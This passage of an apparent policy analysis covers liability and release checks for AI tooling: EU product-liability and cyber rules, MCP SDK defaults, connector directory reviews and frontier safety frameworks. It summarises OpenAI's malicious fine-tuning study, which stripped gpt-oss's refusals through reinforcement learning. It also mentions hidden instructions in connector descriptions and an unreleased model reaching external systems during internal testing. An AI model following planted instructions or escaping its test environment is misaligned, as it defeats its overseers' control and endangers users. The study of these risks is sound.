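The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. American courts struggle with whether software is a product. Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. The manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced if a hacker also contributed to the damage.

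The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. But it is not liable if the defect comes from someone else's design of the finished product, which raises the same argument about the valve.

The directive would do little for the dental patients because it covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover the theft of records, so the patients would have to rely on data-protection law. A hobbyist whose coding assistant ran a malicious program that deleted family photographs would have a better claim under the directive.

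The directive does not cover free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. When a business builds such non-commercial software into a product it sells, the business is liable for the defects rather than the volunteer who wrote the software. The directive's recitals presume that non-profit organisations supply software non-commercially, so the transfer to the Linux Foundation may help keep the SDKs outside the directive. An SDK that a company maintains to support its paid services is harder to classify, and no court has yet had the chance to decide the question.

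The Cyber Resilience Act imposes duties on manufacturers of connected products even if no one has been hurt. From 11 September 2026, they must report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must sell products with a secure default configuration and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and take care when choosing components, including free ones. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

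The Act probably requires what OX asked for, but of somebody other than Anthropic. A free component meant for other manufacturers' products falls under the full duties only if its original maker earns money from it. The recitals treat providing a platform through which the maker sells other services as a sign of commercial activity, so Anthropic's position is arguable. A foundation that supports open-source software for commercial use is a "steward" with lighter duties. It must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with regulators, who can't fine it.

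The booking company, which sells software built on the SDK, is the natural target of the Act if the Act covers its product. The Act does not cover some services that run entirely on the provider's own computers.

### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply, even if someone else is more to blame. OX essentially argues that Anthropic could change one default, while thousands of developers must each discover the danger and deal with it.

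These figures are invented to illustrate the comparison. Suppose 20,000 applications use the local mode, and 4,000 of them accept the setting from outside. Each developer who adds a check independently spends $2,000, but only 2,400 of the 4,000 realise they need one. Each exposed application has a 1% chance a year of a break-in costing $200,000, an expected annual loss of $2,000.

Now suppose the SDKs refuse outside commands by default. Changing each of the ten SDKs costs $50,000. Of the 4,000 risky applications, 3,000 switch to a fixed list for $1,000 each, which is cheaper because the SDK does the checking. The other 1,000 turn the check off. The remaining 16,000 applications were never at risk but spend $50 each checking that the update hasn't broken anything.

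| First-year cost | Each developer adds a check | The SDKs refuse by default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the SDKs | $0 | $0.5 million |
| Changing the risky applications | $4.8 million | $3.0 million |
| Testing the other applications | $0 | $0.8 million |
| Expected break-ins | $3.2 million | $2.0 million |
| Total | $8.0 million | $6.3 million |

The safer default saves more than it costs, but by less than the slogan "one fix against thousands" suggests. Most of the cost falls on developers who have to adapt, and Anthropic pays only $0.5 million. If testing the harmless applications cost more than about $156 each, or if more than 2,700 of the 4,000 developers turned the check off, the default would cost more than it saves in its first year. It does better in later years because it prevents another $1.2 million of expected losses annually and the changes are already paid for.

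Fewer than the assumed 60% of developers may fix their own applications. When OX published, three of the ten products on its list had a patch, even though their developers had received a private warning. A lower rate would strengthen the case for changing the default.

Anthropic would pay to change the SDKs, but nearly all the savings would go to others, so it has only a weak financial reason to make the change unless the law or its customers give it a stronger one. The Hand formula corrects for this by including losses to strangers, but it also includes the burden on honest developers.

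The party that can prevent harm most cheaply also differs between applications. For coding assistants, it is probably the assistant's maker, who can stop the agent from editing its own settings. The SDK's maintainers can't tell whether a given settings page is open to the public. A login on the booking company's page would have stopped the thief at little cost, and only the booking company could have added one.

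## What AI companies check before they release tooling

A vendor has its best chance to catch an unsafe default, or a dataset full of pirated books, before it publishes. AI companies have written detailed rules for releasing powerful models and for listing other people's software in their directories. Written rules for publishing their own code, such as recipes, example scripts and SDKs, are much harder to find.

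### Directories of connectors and plugins

A connector is a program that lets an AI assistant use an outside service through MCP. A plugin is a package of add-ons, which can include a connector. Anthropic and OpenAI run directories of connectors and plugins, and both check submissions before listing them.

Anthropic scans each connector automatically when its author submits it, and by default lists it with the label "Community". It may then give connectors that look highly useful a slower review, in which staff test every function, before labelling them "Verified". Staff therefore review the connectors that seem most useful, which aren't necessarily the ones that could do the most damage. They might never test a little-used connector that reads medical records.

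Most of the criteria protect the person using the connector. For example, Anthropic rejects a connector that combines reading and changing data in a single function, because Claude uses each function's labels to decide whether to ask the user for permission. It also rejects descriptions that contain hidden instructions to the model. Only a few criteria restrict a connector's purpose. Anthropic rejects connectors that transfer money or generate images, video or audio with AI models, and the rule on generated media would keep out a nudification service.

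If the marketing firm with the kettle reviews submitted a connector for posting on somebody else's shopping site, the connector would probably fail Anthropic's review, because authors must use their own services or ones they may legitimately pass requests to. But the shopping site could list its own connector for posting reviews, and the firm could use that. The firm could also add a custom connector to Claude without going through the directory.

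Anthropic says it reviews Verified connectors for security, reliability and compatibility, but it warns on its directory page that verification "isn't a security audit". Claude can also suggest any listed connector during a chat, including one that has passed only the automated scan. Anthropic is then recommending software that its staff may not have examined, which makes it harder to describe the directory as a neutral catalogue. Its directory terms allow it to remove any listing at any time and for any reason.

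In May 2026 Anthropic opened a similar directory of plugins for Claude Code, its coding agent. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches official Claude Code plugin directory on GitHub* (2026) reported that all submissions go through automated screening and some earn a badge after stricter human review. Anthropic cautioned that even listed plugins may load outside software it has not verified.

OpenAI opened its ChatGPT directory to outside developers in December 2025. It reviews apps against its public guidelines before listing them, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI now accepting ChatGPT app submissions from third-party devs*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025) quotes a rule that apps must follow OpenAI's usage policies, suit all audiences and respect the terms of any outside service whose content they use. That rule gives third parties some protection. For example,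 a shopping site's terms may well ban fake reviews. The submission process has since changed. According to xmcp's *How to submit your ChatGPT MCP app*, a guide from the makers of a tool for building connectors, developers now upload a plugin package, fix the problems an automated check finds, and submit it for review.

Anthropic organised its checklist around the most common reasons for rejection, so it evidently rejects some submissions. Neither company states in its rules how many it rejects, and a low rejection rate could mean either careful authors or weak checks. Weak checks are plausible, because most of the public directories that OX Security tried accepted its test server.

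### The companies' own code

A search of OpenAI's and Anthropic's public documents found no written procedure for checking, before release, how people might misuse the companies' recipes, example code or dataset scripts. Either company may have an unpublished one. Software developers commonly review each other's code before releasing it, but they usually check whether it works and is secure, and a recipe for tuning a model to write fake reviews can pass both checks.

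The public record on SDKs mostly covers what companies do after a complaint. Anthropic responded to OX's report by issuing new MCP guidance rather than changing the default, and Google took a similar view.

An earlier check of NVIDIA's scripts for The Pile could have taken little effort, since reading the dataset's paper would have given a reviewer reason to question them. If anyone at NVIDIA did read it, the company still supplied the scripts to customers.

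Meta's recommended settings for fine-tuning Llama 2 were generally safer than the alternatives Qi and colleagues tried, though Meta may not have chosen them for that reason.

Microsoft and Hugging Face also host code and models that other people upload, and their best-documented action on these uploads comes after publication. Microsoft's GitHub took down a researcher's exploit code only after the researcher had posted it, and people uploaded thousands of models of real people to Hugging Face despite its rule on consent.

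| Type of tooling | Written check | When it happens | Evidence that companies apply it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connectors and plugins in a directory | Anthropic: automated scan, with human tests for some. OpenAI: automated check and review | Before listing; Anthropic can also remove a listing later | Anthropic publishes common reasons for rejection |
| Recipes, example code and dataset scripts | None found at OpenAI or Anthropic | No stated time | NVIDIA's scripts for The Pile reached customers |
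| SDKs and agent kits | Security guidance that developers are supposed to follow | Often after somebody reports a flaw | Anthropic changed its MCP guidance but not the default |
| Files that users upload to a hosting site | The site's content rules | Mostly after upload | GitHub removed exploit code; Hugging Face's consent rule missed thousands of models |
| Hosted fine-tuning | OpenAI and Microsoft screen data and test the tuned model | Before and after training | Customers complain of blocked models |
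| Downloadable model weights | Frontier safety frameworks | Before release | OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss |

### What the safety frameworks cover

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most powerful models and deciding what safeguards they need. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, lists 12 companies with such a policy. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, but not Hugging Face.

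The current frameworks from the three largest developers define their scope mainly in terms of models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks from "the high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU law, applies to "covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally" and to some that it uses internally.

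Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is slightly broader. Anthropic promises regular reports on the risks of its "models and actions", and publishing an SDK is an action. But the policy's list of what each report must cover includes only models.

These documents do cover tools as a way to make a model more capable. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the highest cybersecurity threshold includes a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. A tester who follows the framework therefore has to consider what the model can do with a browser or a terminal, which is different from assessing what a customer could do with a fine-tuning recipe.

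The frameworks concentrate on models for good reason. They cover dangers such as biological weapons, where the model supplies the scarce knowledge and an SDK adds little. They also set a very high threshold for harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's governance framework uses a lower threshold for a single incident, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Fake kettle reviews, a deepfake of a classmate and a dental practice's stolen records fall far below both thresholds, so extending the frameworks to tooling would still leave out most customer misuse.

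Both companies say they deal with lesser harms in other ways. Anthropic points to its usage policy, for instance, but that policy does little about someone who downloads a free recipe and runs it on their own machine.

The frameworks keep changing. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards stage by stage, from research through internal use to public release.

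### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

Before OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Anyone could download and retrain the models, so testing whether they refused harmful requests would have shown little about what people could turn them into.

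They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They first removed the model's refusals through reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers the trainer wants. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests cut refusals to nearly zero without making the model noticeably less capable.

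They then trained it in two dangerous fields:

- **Biology:** the model learned to use a web browser while answering questions from several biology datasets. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors into laboratory procedures, and the new model had to find them.
- **Cybersecurity:** the model practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text. It had a terminal, standard security-testing programs and a browser that blocked sites with the solutions.

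OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, its own closed model, which it had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, a leading open-weight model, when both it and R1 had a browser. The retrained model was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

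Cybersecurity training made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated company networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Many failures came from ordinary mistakes, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the High threshold in either field. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

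The study is a serious attempt to test a product as a hostile customer would use it, and the researchers openly acknowledge its weaknesses. They did not retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. On the other hand, they had limited training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Most of the biology tests were also harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work.

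Wallace and colleagues also mention that one model may be easier to fine-tune than another, which their scores do not measure. They gave their imagined attacker a training system and expertise that most people lack, but a good recipe or a rented service like Tinker supplies some of both. The study estimates how far a well-equipped attacker could get, but not how many more people could get that far once somebody publishes convenient tools.

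Thinking Machines ran much the same tests on Inkling in 2026. Each result applies only to the model tested. A year after OpenAI found that gpt-oss was below its "High" threshold, eWeek reported that OpenAI's models were reaching "Critical", the threshold above that.

The cost of Qi's experiments shows that a vendor could test a recipe the same way for very little money. It could run the recipe with its default settings on a few ordinary datasets and one harmful one, then compare the model's refusals before and after. An honest customer, such as the school with the homework helper, could learn from the results what the defaults do to the model, but the test wouldn't stop a fraudster, who wants the refusals gone.

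### Why builders of components leave misuse to others

David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Many did not think it was their job, or within their power, to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines. Widder and Nafus linked this to modularity, which means building software from separate parts that different people can make without knowing much about the whole. As *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the finding, engineers take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain.

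Modularity is also why software works as well as it does. A programmer who writes a tool that turns words into numbers can't investigate every company that might use it, and very little software would exist if programmers had to. But the same way of thinking can spread to choices that programmers do control. Whoever wrote NVIDIA's script for The Pile controlled which dataset it named, just as the maker of a fine-tuning recipe chooses the worked example and the maintainers of an SDK choose its defaults.

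Engineers held similar views before the current AI boom. In the interviews for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers thought of harm mainly as physical injury and left the main responsibility with users, even when they were committed to preventing harm. One developer who worked on healthcare AI felt directly responsible for some users' well-being. That suggests distance from the people affected influences how responsible developers feel, and someone who publishes a downloadable script is very far from those people. Interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, though, or whether they lead to worse products.

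When companies build a product together, each may have someone else to blame. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of who bears the harm from AI supply chains, describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which poor record-keeping makes it hard to find where something went wrong or who could fix it. *No One to Blame* (2026) goes further and treats gaps between organisations as one of the conditions that make accountability for AI impossible. That is too pessimistic, since Microsoft established enough from its own business records to cut off some of an Israeli military customer's services, and Judge Tigar easily singled out a few scripts from a large NVIDIA framework.

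*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why a company using a finished AI system may not know about risks that its suppliers created. The suppliers may keep the risks confidential or not know about them, or the risks may appear only when the suppliers' products work together. MCP's local mode became dangerous in this last way when developers put it behind public web pages. The paper would keep the main responsibility with the company using the system, but give suppliers a share based on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm.

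### What the AI Act requires vendors to tell customers

Under Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose AI model must give documentation to businesses that plan to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must be enough for those businesses to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers that publish a model's weights and other details under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

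Enforcement began a year later. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites businesses to report model providers that break these rules. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones, which may discourage a small firm from reporting a provider it depends on.

Customers who fine-tune a model seldom take on these duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under the Commission's 2025 guidance, somebody who modifies a model becomes its provider only in limited circumstances. The Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary LoRA tuning uses far less than that.

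Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires a written agreement between supplier and customer for tools as well as models, but only those used in high-risk systems. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, may publish free template terms for these agreements. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the requirement does not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it along with most other high-risk rules. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

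If a recruitment firm uses a paid agent kit to build a program that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use, the kit's vendor will have to agree in writing from December 2027 what information and technical help it will provide. If the firm uses a free open-source kit instead, the vendor will owe it nothing under Article 25(4), although the firm needs the information just as much. The exemption spares volunteers from negotiating with every business that downloads their code, but it also covers large companies that give tools away to attract customers for their paid services.

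The exemption in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models. The publisher of a free open-weight model may therefore need a written agreement with any customer who puts it in a high-risk system, even if Article 53 does not require the publisher to document the model. It is hard to see how this will work when most customers download the weights without contacting the publisher.

Article 25 also covers customers who change the purpose of a finished AI system. If a customer turns a general assistant into a program that ranks job applicants, the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious vendor will probably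 put this ban in its terms, leaving customers who ignore it without the vendor's help.

These duties help customers who want to comply with the law. A vendor can meet them without asking what anyone is building, so they would not have hindered the marketing firm. They also would not have helped the booking company whose settings page let a thief run programs. An assistant that books dental appointments is probably not high-risk, and the MCP SDKs are free and open source, so neither article would have required Anthropic to warn the company about the local mode.
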